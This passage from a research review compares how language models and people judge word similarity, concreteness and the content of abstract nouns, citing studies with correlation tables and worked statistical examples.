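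The evidence is against the idea that verbs are difficult because so many of them are abstract. Gerz and colleagues broke the results down by the meaning of the verb, and all three text-only models in that analysis scored lowest on verbs of motion, between 0.11 and 0.23, compared with 0.27 to 0.32 on verbs of psychological state. In the study by Pezzelle and colleagues, BERT's correlation fell from 0.40 on all the verb pairs to 0.14 on the 210 pairs in which both verbs were concrete. Giving models pictures made little difference, perhaps because a still photograph captures little of what distinguishes one movement from another.

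These results are consistent with the view that people understand "kick" partly by mentally re-enacting the movement. If so, a model without a body would do worst on words for bodily action, not on words such as "believe". But BERT's score on the concrete verbs comes from a small, unusual subset, and a narrower range of human ratings in that subset could by itself lower the correlation.

Models probably also have trouble with opposites such as "stay" and "leave", which tend to occur in similar sentences. This can't be the whole explanation, since adjectives have opposites too, and the early models did best on adjectives. Hill and colleagues point out that verbs usually need other words to complete them. "Leave", for example, needs someone who leaves and something to leave. A model might therefore learn verbs better if it were given the grammar of each sentence. When Gerz and colleagues compared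 two versions of the same model trained on Wikipedia, the version with grammatical information scored 0.31 and the plain one 0.27. With a larger collection of text, the difference shrank to less than 0.01.

The models also scored lower on rare verbs and on verbs with several senses. People's ratings varied about as much for rare verbs as for common ones, so here too the lower scores were mostly due to the models rather than disagreement among raters.

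### What changed with GPT-4

Language models have since closed most of the gap on verbs. In *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, Trott (2024) gave GPT-4 nearly the same instructions as the human raters and asked it to rate the similarity of each word pair. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.86 on SimLex-999 and 0.81 on SimVerb-3500. On SimLex-999, GPT-4 was closer to the average human rating than a typical rater was. On SimVerb-3500 it was slightly less close than a typical rater, which was not the case on any of the other five datasets with a human comparison.

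Part of the improvement may come from the change of method. The older studies calculated similarity from embeddings, whereas Trott asked GPT-4 to rate it directly, and a model can use the instructions to distinguish similarity from association. Both sets of human ratings had also been public for years, so GPT-4's training data may have included some of them.

Trott then looked at where GPT-4's ratings of the SimLex pairs were furthest from people's. Errors were 0.55 of a point larger for verbs than for adjectives. They also grew with concreteness, by about 0.15 of a point from each quarter of the pairs to the next, or 0.45 between the most abstract quarter and the most concrete. If GPT-4 were worse at judging abstract words, we would expect the opposite. Errors can be large even when the correlation with people's ratings is high, though. For example, a model that rated all concrete pairs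 one point too high could still put every pair in the right order.

Some of the largest disagreements involved "wife" and "husband", "groom" and "bride", and "south" and "north". The first two pairs are concrete, and their similarity is open to dispute because a husband and a wife are both spouses but also counterparts. If several of the concrete pairs are like this, the rise in errors may be due more to counterparts than to concreteness.

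Verbs gave a similar result. GPT-4 rated opposites an average of 2.5 points more similar than people did, and it overrated pairs such as "win" and "defeat", "push" and "tug", and "multiply" and "divide". Gerz and colleagues had told their raters to give opposites a low score. GPT-4 made this error even though its ratings correlated highly with people's overall. The error would matter more for evaluative words, many of which have a direct opposite, than for words for tools or animals. GPT-4 may still represent "push" and "tug" as opposites but give more weight than people do to the fact that both are ways of moving something by force.

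This breakdown is for a single model that is now several generations old. Xu and colleagues' score for LLaMA3-70B covers all of SimLex-999, so it can't show whether newer models still match people's judgments less well for abstract nouns or verbs.

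## How much of an overall score comes from telling concrete words from abstract ones?

A model can match people well on a mixed list of words even if it captures little more than which words are concrete. People rarely judge "hammer" and "justice" to be similar, so any model that separates things from ideas will agree with them on such pairs. If a list has equal numbers of concrete and abstract words, more than half of the possible pairs contain one of each, so this distinction can account for much of the score. In a study of 40 German nouns, removing concreteness from the models' embeddings reduced their agreement with people by about a fifth.

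### How a mixed list can inflate agreement

Three concrete words, "hammer", "nail" and "banana", and three abstract ones, "justice", "fairness" and "theory", make 15 pairs. In an invented example, people and a model both put the nine mixed pairs at the same large distance, but rank the other six in exactly opposite orders. Rank 1 is the most similar pair.

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| hammer, nail | 1 | 6 |
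| justice, fairness | 2 | 5 |
| hammer, banana | 3 | 4 |
| nail, banana | 4 | 3 |
| justice, theory | 5 | 2 |
| fairness, theory | 6 | 1 |
| each of the nine mixed pairs | 11 | 11 |

The mixed pairs share ranks 7 to 15, which average 11. The short formula for Spearman's correlation assumes there are no ties, so we need the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks. For each pair, we multiply its distance from the average rank, 8, in one column by its distance from 8 in the other, and add the products. The mixed pairs contribute 9 × 3 × 3 = 81. The other six contribute 104 even though their order is reversed, because their ranks are all below 8 in both columns. The total is 185, and a perfect match would give 220, so the correlation is 185/220, or about 0.84.

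Over the six unmixed pairs alone, the correlation is −1. This model rates "fairness" as closer to "theory" than to "justice", yet its overall score looks excellent. A model that put the six pairs in random order would average 0.92 overall. A longer list only partly solves the problem. With 20 words of each kind, completely reversing the order of the unmixed pairs would still leave an overall correlation of 0.73. Kendall's tau-a, which Nili and colleagues recommend when there are many ties, gives a lower score of 0.37 for the example.

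Real data are messier, but researchers can check for the problem by scoring different kinds of pair separately. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) did this with 67 words for people, animals, natural things and man-made objects. It compared several models with eight people who had rated how related the words were in each of the 2,211 pairs.

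| Correlation with people | All pairs | Same category | Different categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.740 | 0.781 | 0.598 |
| GloVe | 0.643 | 0.801 | 0.485 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.456 | 0.472 | 0.293 |

All three models did better within categories than on the whole list, so mixing categories did not inflate the overall scores. But the overall score was a poor guide to which model was better, since GPT-4o was well ahead of GloVe on all pairs and slightly behind it within categories. The models that agreed best with people tended to rate pairs from different categories, such as "cow" and "phone", close to zero, while people made finer distinctions. All 67 words are concrete, so the study can't show how much a contrast between concrete and abstract words would add to the overall score.

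### Removing concreteness from embeddings

In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) included abstract words. They grouped 811 German nouns by their fastText embeddings and took 40 from a single group, so that the words would be fairly close in meaning. The nouns varied in concreteness and in how common they were. All had five to nine letters, and the researchers also controlled for how closely their spelling resembled that of other words.

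Forty people did an odd-one-out task that covered all 9,880 possible triplets of nouns. The task did not draw attention to concreteness, although the same people also rated each noun's concreteness in a separate task. Iaia and colleagues calculated a distance for each pair of nouns by averaging people's choices over the 38 triplets that contained the pair. They correlated these human distances with cosine distances from German versions of five models. The correlation was 0.53 for word2vec, 0.51 for fastText, 0.37 for a larger version of BERT, 0.24 for a smaller one, and 0.14 for GPT-2.

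Concreteness ratings alone did about as well as the best of these models. The difference between two nouns' ratings correlated at 0.53 with how far apart people placed them, after controlling for word frequency, length and spelling.

To remove concreteness from the embeddings, the researchers used ridge regression. For each position in the embedding, the regression predicts the number x from the word's concreteness c:

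predicted x = a + b × c

Here a and b are the same for every word. Ordinary regression chooses them to minimize the squared errors. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λb², which keeps b closer to zero. The researchers subtracted the predicted number from the actual one at every position, recalculated the distances between words from what was left, and compared them with the human distances again. If people and models agree partly because both separate concrete words from abstract ones, the correlation should fall.

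Suppose three words have concreteness ratings of 1, 3 and 5, and the numbers at one position in their embeddings are 1, 4 and 4. Ordinary regression gives a slope of b = 0.75 and predicts 1.5, 3 and 4.5. Subtracting these predictions leaves −0.5, 1 and −0.5, which no longer rise with concreteness. The middle word still stands out, because a straight line can't remove a curved relationship. With a penalty of λ = 8, b is only 0.375, and the remainders are −1.25, 1 and 0.25. The remainder is still higher for the word rated 5 than for the word rated 1, so the penalty also leaves some of the straight-line relationship in place.

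After the removal, Iaia and colleagues found that agreement with people fell by 20.6% on average. For word2vec it fell by 26%, from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, length or spelling in the same way caused no comparable drop, so the loss was not just a side effect of the removal method. The percentage is least meaningful for GPT-2, because its agreement was only 0.14 to begin with and a fifth of that is about 0.03.

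### What people and models share besides concreteness

Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and language models converge on concreteness "but not on other dimensions". Their results support the importance of concreteness but not the claim about other dimensions, because about four fifths of the correlation remained after the removal. The loss looks larger when measured as shared variance (the square of the correlation), which fell from 28% to about 15% for word2vec, but more than half of it still remained.

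The original correlations support the same conclusion without relying on the removal. If people and a model had only concreteness in common, the correlation between them would equal the product of their correlations with concreteness. People's correlation with concreteness is about 0.53, so word2vec could correlate with people at 0.53 only if its distances followed differences in concreteness perfectly. They don't, since they also reflect how common the words are, so people and word2vec must share something else.

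The study can't show what that is. Frequency, length and spelling have little to do with meaning. An appendix also considers imageability, which is how easily a word brings a picture to mind, and valence, which is how pleasant it is. But two nouns can be similar because both belong to law or to family life, and the study did not control for subject matter. A safer, narrower conclusion is that concreteness contributed more to agreement than frequency, length or spelling did.

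Removing one feature at a time can also make shared information seem less important than it is. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, show this with brain scans of seven people listening to stories. They predicted brain activity from the internal states of LLaMA2-7B, and separately from scores of each word on 65 properties, such as "face", "music" and "pleasant". The properties could predict 71% of what the model could predict. Removing any one property reduced this shared part by about 3% at most, but removing the 20 most influential together reduced it by 27%. Many of the properties overlap, so when one is missing, others supply much of the same information. The same may be true of whatever else people and word2vec share.

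Concreteness also mattered in the brain data. Kolling and Toneva compared the ten properties with the most concrete names to the ten with the most abstract names. The concrete ones overlapped more with the model in the brain activity they explained, both across the whole brain and in three of four language regions. But this compares properties rather than words, and the model and the properties together explained only about 4% of the variation in brain activity. Four language models also produced the property scores, and two of them are from the same family as LLaMA2-7B, which could exaggerate the overlap.

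People and models can also disagree because they weight concreteness differently. In an earlier analysis of the German odd-one-out task, Wiebers, Iaia and colleagues found in *Concreteness is inherent to human and language model word meaning* that fastText predicted people's choices better when they added concreteness as a separate predictor. People apparently relied on concreteness more than fastText did. A model that gave it more weight might therefore agree with people better on this list without distinguishing abstract nouns from one another any better.

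### How far to trust the figure of one fifth

The true contribution of concreteness could be larger or smaller than a fifth. The regression removes only linear relationships, so some information about concreteness may remain in the embeddings, in which case a fifth is too low. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) notes that there is no prior reason to assume neural networks encode concepts linearly, and describes removing nonlinear relationships as an open problem.

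But linear removal can also take out too much. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which such methods removed useful information along with the target concept. Troche and colleagues found that abstract nouns tend to be more emotional than concrete ones, so subtracting whatever varies with concreteness probably removes some emotional meaning too. Part of the drop may therefore come from losing that emotional meaning.

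The figure also depends on which nouns are tested. Iaia and colleagues chose nouns that varied in concreteness, so concreteness could affect the score. It would matter much less for a list of tools, and perhaps more for a list of fruits and virtues. With only 40 nouns, a few unusual words could shift the result noticeably.

Another limit is that the models date from 2013 to 2019 and the study used their input embeddings. In BERT and GPT-2, an input embedding is what the network looks up for a word before it processes the surrounding text. It leaves out most of what these models learned, which may help explain why they scored below the much simpler word2vec. It also gives "window" the same position in "a broken window" and "a window of opportunity".

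### Concreteness inside newer models

Newer models adjust a word's concreteness to its context. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) studied four models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS families. They showed each model sentences from Wikipedia, asked how concrete a noun was in its sentence, and recorded the model's internal state at the end of the question. At each layer, they subtracted the average state for abstract nouns from the average for concrete nouns to get a direction, then combined the directions into one. They tested whether a noun's position along this combined direction could distinguish literal from figurative uses.

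From the middle layers onwards, a randomly chosen literal use scored as more concrete than a randomly chosen figurative one about 90% of the time. Much of the contrast between concrete and abstract therefore lies along a single direction in these layers, so linear removal might work better there than expected. But Ghosh and Jiang warn that this direction may also encode related features of meaning. Their question also told the models to think about concreteness, which the German odd-one-out task did not.

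Large differences in concreteness are easier to detect than small ones. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Qwen3 and Gemma3 models. The classifiers could separate very concrete words from very abstract ones in the early layers, but had the most difficulty with small differences in concreteness among abstract words. A model can still accurately distinguish the meanings of words that are about equally abstract, such as "justice" and "theory".

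*Do LLMs Encode Human-Aligned Representations of Semantic Concreteness?*, a conference poster from October 2026 by Yao, Duan and colleagues, comes closest to repeating the removal in newer models. They switched off the individual units in Gemma2-9B-IT and Qwen3-8B that did most to predict human concreteness ratings. In Gemma, the correlation between the model's concreteness ratings and people's fell from 0.472 to 0.189, whereas switching off random units reduced it only to 0.423. The effect was much weaker in Qwen, where the correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.660, compared with 0.695 when random units were switched off.

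Yao and colleagues also used the models' internal states to predict activity in the angular gyrus, a brain region that responds to concrete concepts. Switching off the concreteness units lowered the prediction score by 0.042 in Gemma and 0.010 in Qwen, while switching off random units raised it slightly in both. This suggests that the concreteness units contribute to the prediction. But the poster does not report the models' similarity scores for pairs of words, so its results can't be compared directly with the 20.6%.

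Telling concrete words from abstract ones may account for more of the overall score in models trained on images. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) found that concreteness shapes the internal representations of vision–language models more clearly than those of text-only models, and that vision–language models rate concreteness more like people do. On a list that mixes concrete and abstract words, such a model could raise its score by separating the two groups, even if it was worse at comparing abstract words with each other. Pezzelle and colleagues found that weakness in the older image-trained models they tested.

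## Do models and people describe abstract words in the same way?

Similarity scores measure how close a model places "justice" to "fairness", but not what either word brings to mind. When researchers ask people and models to describe abstract words, the answers differ a great deal. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models' descriptions include feelings less often than people's do and rely more on loosely related words. Even where sights and actions appear about as often in a model's descriptions as in people's, they tend to appear for different words. The mismatch is worse for abstract words than for concrete ones, but it is large for both.

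### One word from start to finish

The human descriptions in the first of their two experiments come from a German study. In *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*, Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018) gave 60 volunteers from Ulm University lists of 50 abstract nouns and asked them to write about four properties, situations or associations for each noun, as spontaneously as possible. Ten people described each noun and gave 3.37 answers on average. The final set has 296 nouns, including "theory", "dignity" and "nightmare".

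Two trained coders sorted the answers. Under their rules, "hug" as an answer to "sympathy" counts as sensorimotor, "friends" as social, and "joy" as an internal state or emotion. "Sun" counts as an association, because it is linked to sympathy but doesn't describe it, and "karma" counts as another abstract concept. Harpaintner and colleagues classed both as verbal association, which left four main categories.

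Chlapanis and colleagues gave 21 models English translations of 293 of these nouns and asked for exactly four properties for each. They ran nearly all the models ten times on each noun and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, sort the answers.

In an invented example, one person describing "nightmare" writes "fear", "helplessness", "darkness" and "bed". The first two are internal states, so internal states make up 50% of this person's answers. The average over ten people might be 60%. In one run, a model might answer "sleep", "horror film", "omen" and "fear". Only "fear" is an internal state, so the share is 25%, and the model's average over ten runs might be 20%.

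One noun can't show whether people and models agree, so the researchers compare the percentages across all the nouns. With just four nouns, again with invented figures, the internal-state percentages might look like this:

| Noun | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| nightmare | 60% | 20% |
| criticism | 50% | 0% |
| fitness | 20% | 10% |
| theory | 10% | 10% |

The averages are 35% for people and 10% for the model. We multiply each noun's two distances from these averages and add the results: 25 × 10 + 15 × (−10) + (−15) × 0 + (−25) × 0 = 100. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances, √(1,700 × 200), or about 583, gives a Pearson correlation of 0.17. A model's score is the average of four such correlations, one for each category.

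A model could mention feelings far less often than people do and still score high on this correlation, as long as it mentioned them more for the nouns where people did too. If the model had given 30%, 25%, 10% and 5%, half of each human figure, the correlation would be 1.

### Fewer feelings and more associations

In the German study, 34% of people's answers were sensorimotor, 33% concerned internal states, 26% were verbal associations and 8% were social. Harpaintner and colleagues find these results difficult to reconcile with Paivio's theory, under which abstract nouns should bring mainly other words to mind. They acknowledge that their instructions, which stressed properties as well as associations, may have reduced the number of verbal associations.

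Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all gave substantially more verbal associations and substantially fewer internal states than people did. Their shares of sensorimotor and social answers were closer to people's. The other models showed the same general pattern. The models' descriptions of abstract nouns therefore fit Paivio's theory better than people's descriptions do.

They also matched content to the wrong nouns. The table gives the correlations for the two best models, the three just named, and the worst.

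| | Average | Sensorimotor | Internal state | Social | Verbal association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.344 | 0.464 | 0.424 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.373 | 0.351 | 0.390 | 0.462 | 0.288 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.258 | 0.400 | 0.213 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.264 | 0.203 | 0.205 | 0.362 | 0.284 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.307 | 0.163 | 0.383 | 0.171 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.196 | 0.262 | 0.115 | 0.262 | 0.144 |
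| Estimated human ceiling | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.964 | 0.971 | 0.992 |

Across all 21 models, the correlation averages 0.35 for social content and 0.22 for verbal association. The lower figure for verbal association may be surprising, since the models are trained on text. Models produce too many verbal associations, often for nouns that make people think of something else.

Larger models did not consistently agree with people more. Qwen3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B and scored almost the same. In the Llama family the larger model did better, but Gemma 3 27B scored below Gemma 3 4B, and the larger of OpenAI's two open models scored below the smaller. Newer models did not consistently score higher either. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.216, below the older Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.296. However, the exact ranking is not very reliable. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.270 in the main results,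 but when Chlapanis and colleagues ran it 100 times as a check, sets of ten runs averaged 0.309.

The models' answers correlated more with one another than with people's, even though the models came from different companies. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models share a way of describing abstract concepts that differs from the human one. Part of the resemblance among the models may come from the method, since they all answered in English, saw the same example and had the same coder, while the people differed from them in all three respects.

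Leaving out feelings probably matters more for some evaluative words than for others. Harpaintner and colleagues found three groups of nouns. For one group of 113, which includes "criticism" and "argument", people mentioned mostly internal states, and more social situations than for other nouns. For another group of 42, which includes "dignity" and "theory", about half of people's answers were verbal associations. A model that responds to "dignity" with other abstract words is answering much as people do, but one that does this for "criticism" leaves out most of what people mention. Across all the nouns, people also gave more internal states for those they rated as more abstract (a correlation of −0.35 with concreteness). If models leave out feelings for every noun, their answers should differ most from people's for the most abstract ones, although Chlapanis and colleagues did not test this.

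### Concrete and abstract words compared

The German study collected descriptions only for abstract nouns, so we need the second experiment to see whether models do better on concrete ones. Kelly, Kenett and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual structure of emotions*, had native English speakers list features of emotion concepts such as happiness, other abstract concepts such as equality, and concrete concepts. They expected people's answers to vary more for emotions, but the answers varied less. Chlapanis and colleagues used 118 emotion words, 118 other abstract words and 119 concrete words from this study, with about 30 people per word.

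The task was a guessing game in which the player gave clues so that a partner could guess a word. The models had to give exactly five clues. The instructions gave "has fur" and "barks" as example clues for "dog", and "after you've failed" and "feel hopeless" for "dejected". They forbade synonyms and mere associations, such as "cat" for "dog", which made the task closer to writing a definition than to saying whatever comes to mind.

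This experiment also coded responses differently, using four categories: taxonomic (what kind of thing it is), entity (what the thing itself is like), situation (where, when or how people encounter it) and introspective (what goes on in somebody's mind). No category covers verbal association, and the instructions discourage it, so the results can confirm that models and people disagree about abstract words, but not that models use too many associations.

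| Correlation with people | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.361 | 0.488 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.348 | 0.393 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.281 | 0.482 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.241 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.199 | 0.531 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.170 | 0.526 |
| Average of all 21 models | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Human ceiling | 0.909 | 0.920 |

All 21 models agreed with people more on the concrete words. The difference ranged from 0.045 for Gemma 3 12B to 0.356 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main text of *The Grounding Gap* gives the best abstract score as about 0.33, but its appendix lists 0.361 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both are far below the ceiling, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

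The models averaged only 0.24 on the abstract words, even though a model could raise its score just by giving more introspective clues for the emotion words on the list than for the others. Similarly, a model can raise its score on a list of concrete and abstract words by separating the two groups.

The figures from Chlapanis and colleagues' comparison show that models have a general difficulty in describing words as people do, and that abstract words make it worse. This is a weaker claim than their own conclusion, which is that the gap is specific to abstract concepts and that models have no general problem with listing properties. Even the best concrete score, 0.531, is far below the ceiling. On average, the models fell 0.67 short of the ceiling on abstract words and 0.49 short on concrete words, so the concrete shortfall was nearly three quarters as large as the abstract one. A different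 appendix gives the concrete ceiling as 0.968, which would make the concrete shortfall even larger.

GPT-3's inconsistent judgments of tools and reptiles in the study by Suresh and colleagues prompted a LessWrong post, *conceptual coherence for concrete categories*. It argued that bodily experience gives people's concrete concepts a stable core, which a language model must lack. This could explain why models describe concrete words differently from people, but not why they all do even worse on abstract words, unless those words also depend on experience, as theories of grounded cognition claim.

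Model size seems to help more with concrete words than with abstract ones. In all five families of open models that the study tested in more than one size, the largest model beat the smallest on concrete words. On abstract words, this was true in only three. The Qwen3 models that can also process images did slightly better than the text-only versions on concrete words and worse on abstract ones. At 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL scored 0.420 on concrete words and 0.224 on abstract ones, compared with 0.417 and 0.317 for the text-only Qwen3. At 4 billion parameters, both differences were small. This resembles what Pezzelle and colleagues found in older models, although the Qwen versions may differ in more than their use of images.

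### Could the method explain the gap?

Comparing German answers with English ones must lower the scores somewhat, since a noun and its translation seldom have exactly the same associations. Two of the German nouns were dropped because they had the same English translations as other nouns. But translation can't be the main reason for the gap, because the second experiment used English for both people and models, and the models' average on abstract words was 0.24, slightly lower than their 0.28 on the translated nouns.

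The instructions also differed. The German participants saw two examples, one of which was "hallucination", with the sensory answers "colourful", "loud" and "hearing voices". This example may have led people to give more sensory answers. The models saw only "sympathy", with "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun", one answer from each category. The models also had to give four answers, while people could stop at three or skip a noun. A forced fourth answer may well be a looser association than the first three, which would add to the models' excess.

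A more serious problem is that ten runs of one model are more like one person answering ten times than like ten people. Ten people have had different nightmares, and the human average reflects all of them. The ceiling describes how well two groups of people would agree, so it is a demanding standard for a single model. Chlapanis and colleagues do not report how well one person's answers would match the group's, which would be a useful comparison.

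More runs would not help much. In the check with Gemma 3 4B, 100 runs gave a correlation of 0.322, only 0.013 above the average for ten runs. Pooling different models might add some variety, but it probably wouldn't close much of the gap because their answers are so similar.

Automatic coding adds its own errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the same category as an expert annotator for 67.2% of 2,077 answers from the first task. The two coders in the German study agreed 76.8% of the time on a harder task, which had eleven categories because they divided sensorimotor answers into seven kinds. The model therefore trailed human coders by more than the difference between these percentages.

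But these errors had little effect on the overall scores. Chlapanis and colleagues took one run each from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and compared the automatic labels with human ones. Correlations were 0.014 higher on average with the automatic labels, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The share of answers in each category changed by about two percentage points at most. This check can't show whether the annotator applied the categories as the German coders had. If the annotator and the German coders distinguished emotions from associations differently, some of the apparent lack of feelings could be due to the coding.

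Coding is less of a worry in the second experiment, where the researchers tested their coder, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on nearly 50,000 answers that the original human coders had labelled. It matched those labels 69.3% of the time, more often than two human coders had matched each other (64.25%). But the 69.3% covers concrete and abstract words together. Clues about feelings and situations are probably harder to classify than "has fur" or "4 legs", so coding errors may explain part of the difference between abstract and concrete words, though they are unlikely to explain a difference as large as Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

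None of these doubts is enough to explain correlations of only 0.2 to 0.4 between models' and people's descriptions, when groups of people would reach 0.9 with each other. But they make the size of the gap uncertain, and they cast more doubt on whether the gap is wider for abstract words than on whether models and people describe words differently.

### What the models represent but leave out

The properties a model lists may reflect only part of what it has learned. Harpaintner and colleagues make a similar point about people. Their participants listed sights and feelings, but this doesn't prove that the brain stores the meaning of abstract words in areas for perception and emotion. A model could pick up information about feelings from text, because emotion words tend to occur near other emotionally charged words, as Kelly and Chrysikou note in *Distinctive Features of Emotion Concepts*.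 The 21 models' answers also came much closer to people's when the models rated words on named qualities such as emotion.

Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for this information inside two of the models, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature has a meaning that people can name, such as food or family.

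To find relevant features, the researchers used existing norms to choose 426 nouns with very high ratings for sensory, bodily, emotional or social content, or very low ratings for concreteness. For each noun, they had a model write ten sentences ending in that noun, then removed the noun. In one sentence, somebody thinks everyone has forgotten their birthday until people jump out of the dark, and the missing word is "surprise". A feature was a candidate if it became active just before several nouns of the same kind.

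The researchers then asked the two models for properties of 751 other nouns and compared the activity of each candidate feature with human ratings of those nouns. For most qualities, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the ratings. Features for space, quantity and time matched less well. These figures are somewhat too high because the researchers picked the best of many features using the same ratings, but with 751 nouns, chance alone would seldom produce a correlation much above 0.15. So these models represent something like the emotional and social content of words while reading a request to describe them.

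To test whether the features affect what the model writes, Chlapanis and colleagues repeated the first experiment while steering Gemma 3 4B, which means holding one feature at a time at a high value. The internal-state feature raised the share of internal-state answers by 9.4 percentage points, and the social feature raised the share of social answers by 14.7 points. The sensory and motor features each raised the share of sensorimotor answers by about 5 points.

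Steering did not close the gap, and Chlapanis and colleagues present it only as a check that they had identified the features correctly. Some of the emotion and social features also respond to words outside their category. Holding an emotion feature at the same high value for every noun pushes the model towards feelings whether the noun is "nightmare" or "theory", so it adds emotion without matching it to the right nouns.

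## Why do direct ratings show a smaller gap, or the reverse?

When researchers name a quality and ask a model to rate words on it, most of the gap seen in free descriptions disappears. Models have matched people best on qualities such as pleasantness and concreteness, and have had more trouble with smell, taste and movement. We would expect the reverse if models were good with physical things and poor with abstractions. But these results compare agreement across qualities, not between abstract and concrete words, and the evidence on abstract words is thinner and mixed.

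### Sensory and non-sensory dimensions

The largest comparison is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one that studied LLaMA3-70B). It uses two sets of human word ratings, the Glasgow and Lancaster norms, which share 4,442 words. It takes seven dimensions from the Glasgow norms, which are based on 829 people: valence (how good or bad something is), arousal (how exciting or calming), dominance (how much in control a word makes one feel), size, gender association, concreteness and imageability. In the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what each word refers to through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts.

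The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and an early version of Gemini. The models replied to the Lancaster questions that they had no body and couldn't experience anything that way, so the researchers changed "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience".

GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for valence, 0.93 for concreteness and 0.91 for imageability. The correlations were lower for touch (0.76) and for actions of the hand and arm (0.66). They were also low for arousal (0.64) and dominance (0.63), so the weaker agreement was not limited to sensory and motor ratings.

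Xu, Peng and colleagues also asked whether a model resembles an individual person as much as another person does. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model was less similar.

| Dimensions | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seven non-sensory | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Six senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Five body parts | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Only GPT-4 succeeded on any of the senses or body parts. The test is lenient because it counts a lack of evidence for a difference as a success, which is more likely when data are sparse. The senses and body parts had much less data, with 105 pairs of people for each sense and 196 for each body part, compared with 22,730 for each Glasgow dimension. That should have produced more successes on the senses and body parts, so the drop is probably real. The standard also depends on how much people agree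 with each other. GPT-4 passed on arousal despite its modest correlation because two people's arousal ratings also match poorly.

The drop looks different when all the dimensions of one kind go into a single dissimilarity matrix. OpenAI's two models did only slightly worse on the senses than on the non-sensory dimensions, and much worse on body parts. Google's two models did about equally badly on senses and body parts. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe movements in writing, so models can learn less about them from text.

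### Ratings of abstract words

None of this shows that models do better with abstract words. People and models rated both concrete words like "flower" and abstract words like "justice" on all 18 dimensions, so the good score for valence and the poor score for smell each cover both kinds of word.

In the first of two checks on the concreteness of the words, Xu, Peng and colleagues recalculated every correlation while holding concreteness constant. The new correlations followed almost the same pattern across dimensions as the old ones (0.93), so the mix of concrete and abstract words does not explain why models do worse on sensory dimensions. This check can't show whether models do worse on abstract words.

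In the other check, the researchers sorted the words by concreteness, divided them into groups of 100 and measured agreement within each group. They found no credible evidence overall that agreement rose or fell with concreteness, but the relationship varied between models and kinds of dimension. On sensory dimensions, agreement may be higher for concrete words. Some earlier work had suggested the opposite, that models might capture the sensory side of abstract words fairly well because those words depend less on the senses. One possible reason for higher agreement on concrete words is that most abstract words get low scores for smell or taste, which leaves few real differences for a correlation to detect.

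In Trott's similarity test, by contrast, GPT-4 made larger errors on concrete pairs than on abstract ones. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) remark in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a guide to collecting word ratings from models, that such systematic errors may mean that models produce their ratings in a different way from people.

Wang, Liang and Zeng (2025), in *Cognitive Alignment Between Humans and LLMs Across Multimodal Domains*, report more disagreement between models and people on abstract concepts. They tested nine models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT families with a framework that breaks word meaning into components suggested by brain research. Larger models were closer to people, particularly on concrete concepts and words that children learn early. Disagreements remained on abstract concepts, space, smell, taste and causal reasoning.

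This preprint and the check by Xu, Peng and colleagues don't directly contradict each other, because they cover different qualities. Models could rate the pleasantness of "justice" as well as that of "flower" and still do worse on the causes or consequences of justice than on those of a flower. If larger models improve mainly on concrete concepts, as Wang, Liang and Zeng found, the gap between concrete and abstract words may grow with model size. There was some sign of this in free descriptions, where larger models improved more reliably on concrete words.

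Models' ratings can also differ from people's on very common words. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* (Hagihara and Miyazawa, 2026) compared people's ratings of 695 words that children learn early with ratings from two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models, on 21 features. The study divided the words into nouns, verbs and adjectives, function words such as "of" and "because", and a mixed group. Models and people differed most on function words. People rate "in" and "more" as more concrete than "of" and "because", whereas the models gave all function words low concreteness scores. For taste, each model gave every function word the same score, so the researchers couldn't calculate a correlation.

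Function words are abstract, but they have little in common with words like "dignity". The result is therefore more useful as a warning about overall correlations than as evidence about abstract words in general. All four models' concreteness ratings correlated above 0.82 with people's over the whole list, and a model can do that well while treating one group of words as interchangeable.

### Sensory ratings in newer models

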